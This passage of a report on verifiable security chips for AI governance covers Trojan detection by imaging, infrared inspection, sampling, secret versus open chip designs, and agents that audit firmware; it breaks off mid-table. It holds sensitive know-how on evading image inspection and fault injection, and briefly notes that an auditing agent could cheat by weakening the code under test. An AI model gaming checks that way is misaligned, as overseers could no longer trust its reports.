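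The many false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip came from bright spots in the images that the program misidentified as vias. According to the paper's text, the new method produced fewer false alarms in three of the four processes, but the paper's own results show fewer in only two. The researchers recommend using the old and new methods together because each can handle image faults that cause errors in the other. The work ran on a laptop and took a person a few hours per library.

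The same scores also revealed a weakness in the libraries. The team compared every pair of cells that had the same width and different logic, since an attacker could exchange those without disturbing their neighbours. Most pairs looked quite different, but every library contained at least one pair that was identical or nearly so:

| Process | Pairs with identical vias | Closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
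| 90 nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | None | XOR and XNOR, scoring 0.97 |
| 40 nm | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 5 | Four of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR |

In all the identical pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. A buffer passes on its input unchanged, and an inverter reverses it. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are the same. The researchers call swapping one cell in a pair for the other an "invisible inversion".

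The method could find every planted change even though some cells look alike, because Moos chose his replacements at random. The average pair scored between 0.35 and 0.5, so a random exchange nearly always produces a visibly different pattern. A competent attacker would study the library first and choose an identical pair. The 2023 test therefore measured how well the method finds careless changes, and the 24 out of 24 result in 2026 is still little evidence of how well it finds careful ones.

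Checking by hand would not help with the identical pairs, because the two cell types in each pair look the same in the images. On the 90-nanometre chip, the matching XOR and XNOR types account for 8,298 cells, and a program can only mark all of them as suspicious or none. Stripping the chip from the front to expose the first layer of wiring might separate some pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect little or no difference between the XOR and XNOR cells there either.

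They also expect more look-alikes in finer processes, where cells have to follow a more regular pattern. The 28-nanometre library had five identical pairs and the highest average similarity. The prediction is plausible but rests on only four libraries, one of them at 28 nanometres.

### What the Ibex demonstration adds

To test whether an attacker could exploit look-alike cells, Dorschel and colleagues produced complete layouts of Ibex, the processor core inside OpenTitan, in 65- and 28-nanometre processes, and made a version of each with a handful of cells exchanged. In simulation, the altered core treated all code as having the highest level of privilege.

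A root of trust relies on its processor to keep ordinary code away from keys and boot checks. With this change, any program on the chip could read the keys or interfere with secure boot, even though the published RTL and firmware were correct. Because a change this small can break the chip's security, an inspector cannot assume that a few unresolved cells out of half a million are harmless.

The team did not manufacture the altered cores or attack them. Even a simple test that made a forbidden request would reveal the change, because the altered core no longer refuses such requests. The researchers say a backdoor that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would require exchanging many more cells, and they did not build one. The demonstration is strong evidence that images alone can miss a serious alteration, but weaker evidence that an attacker could get it past all other tests.

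The findings apply to one set of images, all taken from the back of the chip with one type of preparation. Some of the pairs might be distinguishable in sharper or different images. The study also assumes an attacker who swaps cells from the foundry's own library and changes nothing else. Such an attacker could be a single employee with access to the files, but a foundry acting as a whole could do far more.

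A foundry could change the doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves, without altering any visible shape. Some electron-microscope techniques reveal doping and could also distinguish certain cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues expect such imaging to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip, so an inspector would probably reserve it for small, critical areas.

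### Keeping look-alike cells out of the design

An easier remedy for exchanged cells is to tell the synthesis program not to use either cell of any pair that looks identical. If a design excluded only the XNOR gate and still used the XOR gate, an attacker could replace an XOR with an XNOR without changing the picture. If the design contains neither, an attacker who inserts one has to put it where the layout shows something that looks different.

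Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 28-nanometre Ibex core. The five identical pairs involved nine types of cell, each in eight variants, so the team excluded 72 cells. The program built the same logic from other gates, which increased the core's area by 0.013%, its delay by 0.047% and its power use by 0.022%.

The overhead is small enough that any governance block that rival states expect to inspect should probably follow the rule. Some difficulty would remain, because the 28-nanometre library also has pairs of cells that differ by only one via, which a speck of dust could hide. Designers also have to apply the rule before production, so it cannot cover the OpenTitan chips that Nuvoton has already sold. Foundries could go further and design their libraries so that no two types of cell share a pattern, as the researchers recommend.

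### Inspecting a chip without destroying it

Examining a chip under the microscope destroys it, so even good images can't show whether the security chip still on the owner's circuit board is genuine. Silicon lets through infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres and above. Huang (2023) used this property to develop IRIS (infra-red, in situ), in which a lamp shines infrared light into the back of a mounted chip and a slightly modified digital camera photographs the circuits underneath.

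In *IRIS*, a December 2024 talk, Huang, who publishes much of his work as bunnie, put the cost of a hand-adjusted version at less than €300 and an automatic one at about €5,000. Aaron Becker, an MIT student, built another low-cost version and published it as *Open-IRIS*. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post on Huang's blog, bunnie studios, the automatic machine can photograph a whole chip in minutes. Huang imagines a few people with such machines publishing reference images, and ordinary owners comparing their own chips with them.

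Infrared light cannot show details much smaller than its wavelength, so IRIS resolves features of about a micrometre. In SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, that is enough to see most gates as fuzzy blobs and make a rough count of them. In a 22-nanometre process, a gate may cover only a few pixels. Huang estimates that an inspector can still limit the number of hidden extra flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, to a couple of dozen. His talk sorts possible alterations by size:

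| Alteration | What an infrared image would show |
|---|---|
| An extra processor, memory or network block | A clear difference |
| 10 to 100 extra gates | Probably a changed pattern of gates |
| Different gates in the same places | Possibly nothing, if the attacker matches their appearance |
| New connections in the middle layers of wiring | Nothing |

Rewiring can be serious because it could weaken a chip's encryption without adding any gates. Huang thinks finding it would take equipment worth more than a million dollars, or techniques that nobody has developed yet.

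IRIS also works only on chips with the back of the silicon left bare, preferably polished. Plastic packages and paint block the view, and heavily doped silicon scatters too much light. In his slides, Huang names Intel as a maker that uses such silicon and adds SMIC, China's largest foundry, with a question mark. If he is right about SMIC, IRIS would work poorly on chips from one of the foundries the Chinese government would be most likely to choose for a governance block.

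### Combining images with electrical tests

To catch smaller changes, Huang proposes combining IRIS with a scan chain, a test circuit that most chips already contain. The scan chain links a chip's storage elements into a line. A tester shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into the line, lets the logic between the storage elements run for one clock cycle, then shifts out the result and compares it with the expected one.

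Scan tests are good at finding accidental defects, but a malicious circuit could detect a test and produce the expected outputs until the test ended. It would need both the altered logic and an unaltered copy, plus gates to switch between them. Infrared images limit how many extra gates a chip can contain. If faking the test would take more gates than that limit allows, a correct result is good evidence that the circuit is genuine. Huang describes this evidence as probabilistic and had not yet found a way to prove how many gates a given test would force an attacker to add.

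A scan test would probably also expose the altered Ibex core, so scan tests and imaging work well together. An inverted gate outputs the wrong value whenever a test pattern reaches it, and exchanging a few cells leaves no room for an unaltered copy of the circuit that could produce the right output instead. Dorschel and colleagues did not study electrical tests, but they recommend them as a routine, inexpensive addition to imaging.

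Buyers can't easily run scan tests because chip makers keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain permanently before selling a chip. They have good reason to, since anyone who can use the chain can read out the chip's entire state, including its keys. Huang suggests letting buyers run the test first and then disable the chain themselves. Inspectors could test a governance block at the factory before anyone installs the keys, but they would then need a way to recognise the same chip later in a data centre.

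### From Precursor to the Baochip-1x

Huang's own devices show how an owner might use these methods. His Precursor, a handheld device for storing passwords and other secrets, uses an FPGA, a chip whose logic the owner loads after buying it, instead of a dedicated security chip. The owner can compile the processor from published source code, and the FPGA's manufacturer could not know in advance which part of the chip would handle the owner's keys. A dedicated chip would make the device much cheaper, but makers of security chips gave owners no way to inspect the chips.

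The Baochip-1x is Huang's attempt at a dedicated chip that owners can inspect. Its main processor is Vexriscv, an open-source core he had already used in Precursor. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes the chip in a package that exposes the back of the silicon. Huang reported in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (2026) that small circuit boards carrying the chip had left the factory in June.

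The most useful thing an owner can check on a Baochip-1x is its memory. A secure device might wipe or hash all its memory at start-up to make sure no foreign code remains. This fails if the chip contains memory that the published design does not mention. bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains that someone could add a few kilobytes without changing the chip's size or noticeably changing its power use. The extra memory could stay disconnected until a secret sequence of numbers activated it, so software would have practically no chance of finding it.

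Even the smallest memory block is easy to see in infrared images. Huang counted the blocks on the Baochip-1x, and the number matched the published source code. He could also check the size of individual blocks. One should hold 1,024 32-bit words. Its storage cells are too small to see, but the circuits that read each column of cells are visible. He counted 16 on each side of the block, for a total of 32, which matches the word length.

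Adding a column would therefore be obvious, but adding a row is harder to rule out. Someone who could only order standard memory blocks from the foundry would get a visibly larger block. Someone inside the foundry who could redraw the block by hand might fit in one more row. Huang thinks an infrared image would probably reveal the extra row at 22 nanometres, but he cannot be sure. He concludes that inspection reduces the amount of memory that could be hidden from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes.

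A few dozen bytes can store a copy of a cryptographic key, but the attacker would also need hidden logic to copy the key there and read it out later. This makes the attack much harder than adding a whole memory block. Huang considers it too expensive to be worthwhile. That may be true for a password manager, but a government trying to escape a limit on its AI chips might be willing to pay for it.

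The images for this analysis came from a laboratory with an expensive laser-scanning microscope. A home-made IRIS shows many of the same details, but less clearly. Its images should be clear enough to count memory blocks but may not be clear enough to examine their columns.

### How many chips to examine

Since the electron microscope destroys whatever it examines, an inspector can use it only on a sample. Suppose each chip has the same chance *p* of going to the laboratory, and *n* of the chips are altered. Each altered chip escapes selection with a probability of 1 − *p*, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

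1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the inspector images one chip in a thousand, this comes to about 10% for 100 altered chips, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. The calculation assumes that imaging always reveals the alteration. If it does so only with a probability of *d*, the chance of discovery falls to:

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

| Altered chips | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
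| 100 | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 1% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% | 5% | 0 |

As *d* approaches zero, so does the chance of discovery, however many altered chips there are. For an invisible inversion, *d* is practically zero with the images that Dorschel and colleagues studied, so an inspector could image every chip in the country and find nothing. Excluding look-alike cells from the design raises *d* at almost no cost, so it would help far more than buying more microscopes.

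The second formula also assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of spotting the change on each altered chip, as would be true if dust were the only obstacle. In practice, an attacker would probably make the same change to every altered chip, and the images would show it either every time or never. If an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the method can reveal the change at all, the overall chance of discovery cannot exceed 50%, even with 5,000 altered chips. Adding a second method that misses different kinds of changes, such as a scan test, would improve the odds more than repeating the first.

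How many chips are altered depends on where the attack happens. A change to the masks affects every chip made with them, so examining a handful would be enough if the change is visible. Becker had this case in mind when he told COMPAMED that checking a few chips from a batch could rule out Trojans with high probability. But an attacker might instead make a small separate run and slip those chips into one customer's deliveries. Huang estimates that an attacker could produce a network chip with a hidden recording function for less than $300,000. If there were only 100 such chips, sampling one in a thousand would miss all of them nine times out of ten.

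To verify an agreement on AI chips, inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves, from data centres as well as the factory. Otherwise, a government that wanted to avoid a limit could send genuine chips for inspection and install altered ones. Sampling one in a thousand from 100,000 chips would destroy 100. At 40 hours each, roughly the time the 28-nanometre chip took, the work would take one microscope five and a half months.

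Infrared inspection reveals fewer kinds of alteration than electron microscopy, but it does no damage, so an inspector can use it on every chip (*p* = 1). Even a single chip with an added memory block should then stand out. Inspectors could photograph all the chips in infrared and send a random sample, plus any suspicious ones, to the electron microscope. An international body overseeing the factory could cover some of the changes that neither method shows.

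### Who has to publish the layout

An inspector without the layout can compare chips with one another, which would expose a chip that differed from the rest but not a change that they all shared. Huang explicitly assumes in his talk that both altered and unaltered versions are in circulation. Finding a shared change requires a reference that does not come from the chips. The Baochip-1x's published RTL can serve as that reference for the memory blocks, but the inspector needs the layout to check individual gates.

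lowRISC and CHIPS Alliance cannot supply it, because they publish RTL and do not produce the finished chips. Nuvoton would have to release the layout of its OpenTitan chip, and each company that uses Caliptra would have to release the layout of at least that part of its own chip. They would also need the foundry's permission, except in open processes such as SkyWater's and IHP's, which are too old for an AI accelerator.

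A partial release might be easier to negotiate. Puschner and colleagues published reduced layouts with anonymised cell libraries, and other researchers could still check every cell. A company could release a list of each cell's type, position and outline without revealing the foundry's drawings. Inspectors would have to photograph the library once to find which cell types look alike, and would need to know each type's logic function to tell a harmless swap from a dangerous one. If the foundry also disclosed the via positions in each cell type, inspectors could compare the chip with the foundry's own patterns and detect a change made to every cell of one type.

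Inspectors can also do this check with a confidential layout. Becker suggested that a chip designer could hire a specialised company and give it the necessary parts of the plans in confidence. Rival states would each want their own inspectors to have the files, but could agree to keep them from everyone else. In either case, the maker should hand over the layout, or at least publish its hash, before the inspectors choose their sample. Otherwise, the maker could alter the layout to match a doctored chip.

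The inspectors would also need the netlist to trace the layout back to the published RTL. An attack through the design software would put the same change into both the layout and the chip, so the two would match under the microscope.

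## Secret and published security chips compared

Chip makers who keep their designs confidential usually argue that secrecy makes a chip harder to attack. Supporters of published designs reply that secrecy also shuts out people who would find flaws and report them. Both effects are real, so the better choice depends on which is larger and on whether the maker can still repair the chip when someone finds a flaw.

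### Anderson's model

In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under standard assumptions, the two effects cancel out. He started from a model engineers use to predict how software becomes more reliable as testers remove its flaws. If random tests hit a particular flaw ε times per hour on average, the chance that it survives *t* hours of testing is e^(−ε*t*). Testers therefore remove the easy flaws early, leaving those that tests rarely hit.

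Anderson gives the mathematics for the whole system in a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Suppose each tenfold range of difficulty starts with about the same number of flaws, which corresponds to a density of *K*/ε. Each flaw contributes its rate ε, multiplied by the chance that it has survived so far. Adding up these contributions gives *E*, the rate at which the next tester or attacker will hit a flaw:

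*E* ≈ ∫ ε × (*K*/ε) × e^(−ε*t*) dε = *K*/*t*

*K* depends on how good the initial design was. If *K* is 1, a system tested for 10,000 hours should withstand about 10,000 hours of attack.

Now suppose that working without the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 5, a flaw that took 10 minutes to find takes 50. If attackers lack the design but testers had it, *E* falls to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers lacked it too, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/λ, and *E* returns to *K*/*t*. The table applies this to 10,000 hours of testing, with *K* = 1 and λ = 5:

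| Who has the design | Testing is worth | An attacker needs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only, after a leak | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Only the maker's engineers and hired evaluators have the design of a conventional security chip, so secrecy should give the maker an advantage over outsiders in testing it. Anderson argues that commercial software soon loses this advantage, because tens of thousands of outside users do far more testing than the maker's staff. Few outsiders have the equipment to test a chip, so a chip maker may keep the advantage longer.

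The same model indicates how much outside help a published chip would need to catch up. Suppose insiders test for *a* hours, and publication attracts *b* hours from outsiders who report what they find. An attacker would need (*a* + *b*)/*K* hours to break the published chip, compared with λ*a*/*K* hours for a secret chip that no outsider tests. The published chip is therefore safer if:

*b* > (λ − 1)*a*

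With λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of internal testing, outsiders would have to contribute more than 40,000 hours, or roughly a year's work by 20 engineers. A government that planned to rely on a governance block could afford that, but the maker of a minor chip could not count on volunteers to do it.

### Where the model breaks down

Anderson's result that open and closed systems are equally secure holds only if a system has many independent flaws, people find them at random, and makers fix each one as soon as anyone finds it. He expected real systems to violate these conditions, and security chips violate most of them.

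The biggest difference is that no update can fix a flaw in the circuitry or boot ROM of a chip already sold. Publishing such a flaw after manufacture therefore helps attackers and gives owners of existing chips little more than a warning. Anderson mentions a similar argument about software by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, that disclosing a flaw hardly makes patched copies safer but makes unpatched copies trivial to attack.

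Very rare flaws also favour attackers. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 flaws, but has only about a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker found.

Flaws can also resemble one another, so finding one quickly leads to the rest. For about 20 years, few people outside the payments industry studied the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and Anderson considered the technology largely ineffective by the time he wrote. Obscurity had delayed the attacks, but it had also left many related weaknesses unfixed.

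*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the American law professor Peter Swire, offers a different way to decide when secrecy is worthwhile. It starts from the contradiction between security experts, who reject "security through obscurity", and the military, which treats secrecy as essential. Swire argues that disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers. One of his variables, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), is how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A hidden trap may work well against an army that attacks once, but it works badly against someone who can attack repeatedly, learn from each failure and tell others, unless the defender can keep changing the trap.

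Swire's model gives mixed results for chips. An attacker can buy several copies, practise on them in private and learn from every attempt, so secrecy becomes less effective over time. However, the defender cannot change the circuit after manufacture, so disclosing the design then helps less than it would for software. Both considerations favour disclosing the design before manufacture, while it can still be changed.

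### Two flaws in certified, secret designs

Infineon, a German company, is one of the largest makers of security chips. Its designs are proprietary, and independent laboratories have certified them many times. Outside researchers nevertheless found serious flaws in its cryptographic software in 2017 and again in 2024:

| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | October 2017 | September 2024 |
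| Time in certified products | At least 5 years | About 14 years |
| Certification | FIPS 140-2, and Common Criteria EAL5+ | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations |
| What the finders studied | Keys that the chips had generated | Electromagnetic emissions from chips they had bought |
| Does an attacker need the device? | No | Yes, for a few minutes |

ROCA was a flaw in how Infineon's library generated keys for RSA, a common encryption and signature scheme. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers, and the library chose primes with a recognisable structure. *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the Czech university laboratory that discovered the flaw, says it had been present in certified devices since at least 2012. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimated that computing a 2048-bit secret key from its public key on rented computers would take at most 17 days and cost at most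 $40,300. On average it would take half as much time and money.

The pattern was visible in the keys, so the researchers did not need to see Infineon's code. In this case secrecy gave the product very little protection, and it kept customers from noticing the method their chips used.

Estonia had issued identity cards containing the affected chips. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the authorities had found no evidence of identity theft when they blocked the cards on 3 November 2017 and replaced their certificates. In 2013 Estonia had published the server code for its online elections, but the flaw was in the cards' proprietary hardware. Anyone who treats "open source" as a guarantee for a governance block could likewise miss a flaw in a layer that was not published.

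Finding EUCLEAK took much longer. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes two years of work at NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, on the chip inside the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites. The YubiKey did not let Roche choose or read its secret keys, so he bought a smart card with a similar Infineon chip that ran his own programs. He measured the card's electromagnetic emissions to reconstruct how Infineon's signature software worked. He found that the time one step took depended on secret data, then confirmed on a YubiKey that this was enough to recover a key.

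The equipment cost about €10,000, excluding a more expensive oscilloscope that he used for some measurements but thought unnecessary. Once he had worked out the method, collecting the measurements from a device took minutes, and the computation took about a day. Design secrecy had delayed the first attacker by two years, but it would cause almost no delay for someone who copied the method. This fits ENISA's assumption that people who repeat an attack seldom need confidential design information.

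Publication would probably have exposed the flaw sooner, since reviewers of cryptographic code routinely check whether the running time depends on a secret, and Roche was surprised to see that it did in such a sensitive operation. But evaluators at these certification levels normally receive design information that the public does not, and they missed the flaw. The evaluations covered the two highest levels of attack resistance in the Common Criteria, so the laboratories were supposed to be looking for this kind of weakness.

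The 80 evaluations probably amounted to far fewer than 80 independent searches, because they covered products that shared the same library, and a laboratory may have had little reason to re-examine code that had passed before. Anderson also argues that evaluators paid by the maker are often far worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the product. Publishing the code would have allowed such people to examine it, but would not have guaranteed that they did.

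Outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the evaluations were. For one Infineon chip, the public certificate database sec-certs lists a shortened security target as public and the laboratory's evaluation reports as confidential. A customer can learn that the chip passed, but not which attacks the laboratory tried.

Roche reported the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon confirmed in July that it had a tested patch, but the patch did not repair every product. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, issued new certificates for three Infineon chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The BSI said that some other products might not accept an update and that their owners would have to manage the risk. It also said that makers of certified parts often deal with other manufacturers, who must then inform their own customers.

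Anderson had warned about such supply chains in 2005. One company may design a smart card's chip, another may manufacture it, and several more may supply the operating system, cryptographic library and protection against side-channel attacks. He argued that secret designs make it easier for these companies to blame one another when the card fails.

### Five breaks in the RP2350

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, invited attacks on its RP2350 chip, the kind of attacks that Infineon's certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. The RP2350, launched in August 2024, is a general-purpose controller that costs about a dollar and supports secure boot. The Japanese engineering blogger Vengineer (2024) noted that month that the chip's boot program and the design of its Hazard3 processor core were both on GitHub, a site for sharing source code.

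The RP2350 is only partly open. Besides its open Hazard3 cores, it contains proprietary processor cores from Arm, and turning on secure boot disables the Hazard3 cores. The one-time-programmable memory that holds its secrets is a ready-made block from a supplier, and Raspberry Pi has not published the layout. An outsider could read the code that checks signatures, but not the complete circuit that runs it.

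In the first public challenge, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from that memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four successful entries, and the company paid each of them the full $20,000. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to examine the chip, found a fifth weakness. All five attacks require physical access:

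| Found by | Technique | Location of the weakness | Repaired in the A4 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Interrupting a power supply | Circuit around the memory | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | Boot program | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | Boot program | Yes |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Boot program | Yes |
| IOActive | Imaging with an ion beam | Memory cells | No |

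Three of the weaknesses were in the boot program, which anyone could read, and two were in hardware whose design was not public. Publishing the program probably helped the researchers find weak instructions, but keeping the hardware design secret did not prevent them from attacking the hardware. IOActive's result was incomplete, since its method revealed combinations of neighbouring bits rather than individual bits.

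Raspberry Pi learned that it had overestimated how well the chip detects voltage glitches, how hard it is to inject several faults in a row, and how much laser attacks cost. A reviewer could not have tested these assumptions by reading source code.

Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* announced the repaired version in July 2025, less than a year after the launch. The engineers left the transistors in place and changed some of the wiring layers above them, which hold the boot ROM's contents and the connections between gates. This is cheaper than redesigning the whole chip, but it can't repair the memory cells, so the company promised advice on storing secrets in a form that is harder to read.

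By then Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million Pico 2 boards, which use the RP2350. The new revision did not fix chips that customers already owned, although changing the settings could block two of the attacks on them. Eben Upton, who heads the company, acknowledged in a comment below the results that the best balance between secrecy and openness may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. He objected to companies pretending that nothing is wrong when attackers already know about a flaw.

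A second challenge opened in July 2025, offering $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on the software that decrypts the RP2350's firmware. Nobody had claimed the prize after almost six months, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, so the company made the task easier by removing some of the randomness that protected the software and supplying an emulator for people without laboratory equipment. It extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 and reported that its own tests could distinguish two extreme keys but not recover a real one. Raspberry Pi does not appear to have announced a winner since.

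That is mildly encouraging, but $20,000 is not much for months of specialist work, and a government agency that found an attack would have no reason to claim the prize. In *Security through Transparency* (2025), Muench, Cullen and colleagues strongly endorsed Raspberry Pi's openness. They had won its prizes or worked for it, so their endorsement is less telling than their technical warning that complicated boot procedures are dangerous, which means a governance block would need a simple one.

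### TROPIC01

Tropic Square, a Czech company, has published more of its chip than Raspberry Pi has. TROPIC01 is a secure element, a small chip that stores keys and signs data for a larger device. CNX Software's *Tropic Square TROPIC01 is an auditable, open architecture, tamper-proof RISC-V secure element* (2025) reported on it in March 2025. Tropic Square publishes these parts:

- the RTL of the chip
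- the application firmware, which runs on Ibex, the same processor core that OpenTitan uses
- the firmware for a separate cryptographic processor, and the compiler that translates it

The company's list of open resources does not include a layout or the foundry's cells. As with Nuvoton's OpenTitan chip, an outsider can review the logic but cannot check a finished chip gate by gate.

TROPIC01 is already in commercial use. Tropic Square says the chip is used in the Trezor Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys, and quotes a maker of single-board computers that also uses it. Both manufacturers have a commercial interest in strong security, but their endorsements don't substitute for an audit.

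The best public sign of outside testing comes from Belgium's KU Leuven. COSIC (2026), the newsletter of the university's cryptography group, reports that the group's Lennert Wouters and Ondřej Staníček of Tropic Square, the chip's maker, gave a joint talk on fault-injection tests of TROPIC01. Tropic Square's involvement makes the work less independent than Roche's, but it also gives the testers suitable samples and someone who can explain what they see.

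CNX Software suggests that an open design lets the community find, disclose and fix flaws. This may be true of the firmware, but Tropic Square would have to pay to manufacture new chips to fix any flaw in the circuitry.

### What a few cases can prove

ROCA and EUCLEAK show that a flaw can remain for years in a secret, certified product, and that outsiders can find it without having the design. The RP2350 shows that inviting attacks can expose weaknesses early enough to fix most of them in the next revision. These cases don't establish whether secret or published chips are safer on average.

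Selection bias is the main problem in comparing secret and published chips. The public learns of a flaw in a secret chip only if someone finds and discloses it. An intelligence agency that broke such a chip would keep quiet, which would make secrecy look better than it is. Secret chips that resisted every attack would not make the news either, which would make secrecy look worse than it is. Nobody knows how many secret chips have been quietly broken or how many have resisted every attack.

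The products also differ in more than openness. The RP2350 is a cheap general-purpose chip whose maker paid people to break it, while Infineon's chips are specialised products that had been on sale for more than a decade. Both Infineon flaws were in the company's software, so they may reflect its habits. But in 2021 NinjaLab also found a side-channel flaw in older security chips from NXP, another large manufacturer with secret designs.

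Counting flaws would not show whether secret or published chips are more secure. When Anderson compared Windows with Linux in 2005, each had about 50 reported security flaws a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. More users should have meant more testing and a more reliable system. He inferred that Linux must have made up the difference through better code or more effective testing, but could not tell which from the totals. He suggested studying code that had split into an open and a closed version. A similar experiment with chips would be much more informative than these cases. Two makers would build the same design, one would publish it, and equally well-funded teams would attack both.

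### The case for secrecy in physical security

Secrecy makes more sense for a chip than for a cipher because a physical attacker has to find the right place and the right moment. An attacker who scans a laser across a 2 by 2 millimetre chip in steps of 10 micrometres has 40,000 positions to try. If the vulnerable instruction could run at any of 1,000 moments, there are 40 million combinations, and trying them all at ten per second would take about 46 days. Real attacks may need many attempts at each combination, and the laser can destroy the chip before the search is finished.

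Publishing different layers would shorten the search in different ways:

| What the attacker knows | Positions | Moments | Time at ten attempts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 1,000 | 46 days |
| Firmware and RTL, which narrow down the moment | 40,000 | 10 | 11 hours |
| Firmware, RTL and layout, which also narrow down the place | 400 | 10 | 7 minutes |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a maker might agree to publish RTL but refuse to publish the layout. The layout would let an inspector check every gate, but it would also show an attacker which parts of the chip to target.

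Well-equipped attackers can find where to aim a laser without a published layout. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described how a team with about $250,000 of equipment chose a target from the public documentation, located it under a microscope and broke the repaired A4 chip. Fraunhofer AISEC had used the same kind of microscopy in its laboratory tests of OpenTitan. A secret layout would therefore deter a thief with a cheap laser much more than a government.

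Supporters of secrecy can also argue, as Anderson does, that attackers can concentrate on one target while defenders have to protect them all. He doubted that volunteers would study the dull parts of a system as closely as an enemy government might. Because European certification awards points for confidentiality, keeping a design secret can also make commercial sense even if it adds little security.

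The best reply is that publication lets people test a design before anyone manufactures it. They can simulate the boot program, skip one instruction at a time and see whether the chip ever accepts unsigned code. If it does, the designers can add another check at almost no cost. Two of the RP2350's boot flaws depended on a single fault, so a thorough simulation might have found them. But the public challenge began only after the first chips were made, when each repair meant changing the masks. OpenTitan's partners kept their RTL public for more than three years before freezing it. AI agents can now search such a design for flaws much faster than volunteers could.

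Simulation can't replace physical tests, as Raspberry Pi's experience with its glitch detectors shows. Designers would still need to make test chips, have laboratories attack them and revise the layout before mass production. For a governance block, that would probably add a year or more to the schedule, but finding a flaw after installation could mean replacing every affected AI chip.

Rival governments would also get less from secrecy than an ordinary chip maker does. A bank can buy a chip with a secret design because its likely attackers don't have to approve that design. With a governance block, the approver may also be the attacker, since each government would insist on examining the design and might later want to escape the limit. Withholding the design from everyone else would slow smugglers and criminals, but the attacker with the most money and the strongest motive would already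 have it, and the governments would lose the outside reviewers.

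## AI agents searching published designs for flaws

Volunteers may never supply the thousands of hours of outside testing that a published chip needs to match a secret one. AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which files to read and which commands to run, can now do some of this work cheaply. In November 2026 MacDonald and colleagues presented MJOLNIR, a system of agents that searches roots of trust for security flaws. They ran it on Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. OpenPRoT is published firmware for chips that check a server's other components before letting them start. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the system's findings as flaws they had not known about.

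### How MJOLNIR works

Many automatic tools look for flaws by trying to make a program crash, but a flaw in a root of trust often causes no crash. For example, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had the necessary privilege. An agent could recognise this as a mistake only if it knew which senders Caliptra is supposed to trust. An agent can also wrongly flag OpenTitan's repeated checks as redundant code if it does not know that they protect against voltage glitches.

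MJOLNIR therefore begins with an agent that reads the project's documents and source code. It summarises the boot stages, the trust boundaries and any deliberate features that might look like mistakes. Every later agent receives this summary and a description, at most 90 lines long, of what the project must protect and from whom.

A separate agent then audits each source file, searching the rest of the project for related code when it needs to. Another agent merges duplicate reports, and a reviewer then tries to reject those that remain. The reviewer must assume that any code it cannot find is safe, and it may call a flaw exploitable only if it can build a step-by-step argument from the source. When the agents used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model on Caliptra's main firmware, the reviewer rejected 71% of the reports it received.

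For each surviving report, an agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw and runs it with the project's own tools, such as a software model of Caliptra's hardware or a simulation of an OpenTitan circuit. An agent could cheat by weakening the code under test, so an automatic check treats the flaw as unverified if the agent changed anything except test code. The reviewer then reads the test and its output. Simulation cannot reproduce some flaws, such as a missing protection against lasers, and MJOLNIR keeps those reports open.

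### What the agents found

MacDonald and colleagues scanned five of their six targets once each, using Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Target | Lines of code | Findings reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, control unit's ROM and message handling | 12,800 | 10 | 9 | $114 |
| Caliptra, identities for other components | 14,300 | 0 | – | $39 |
| OpenTitan, ROM_EXT boot firmware | 1,300 | 3 | 3 | $47 |
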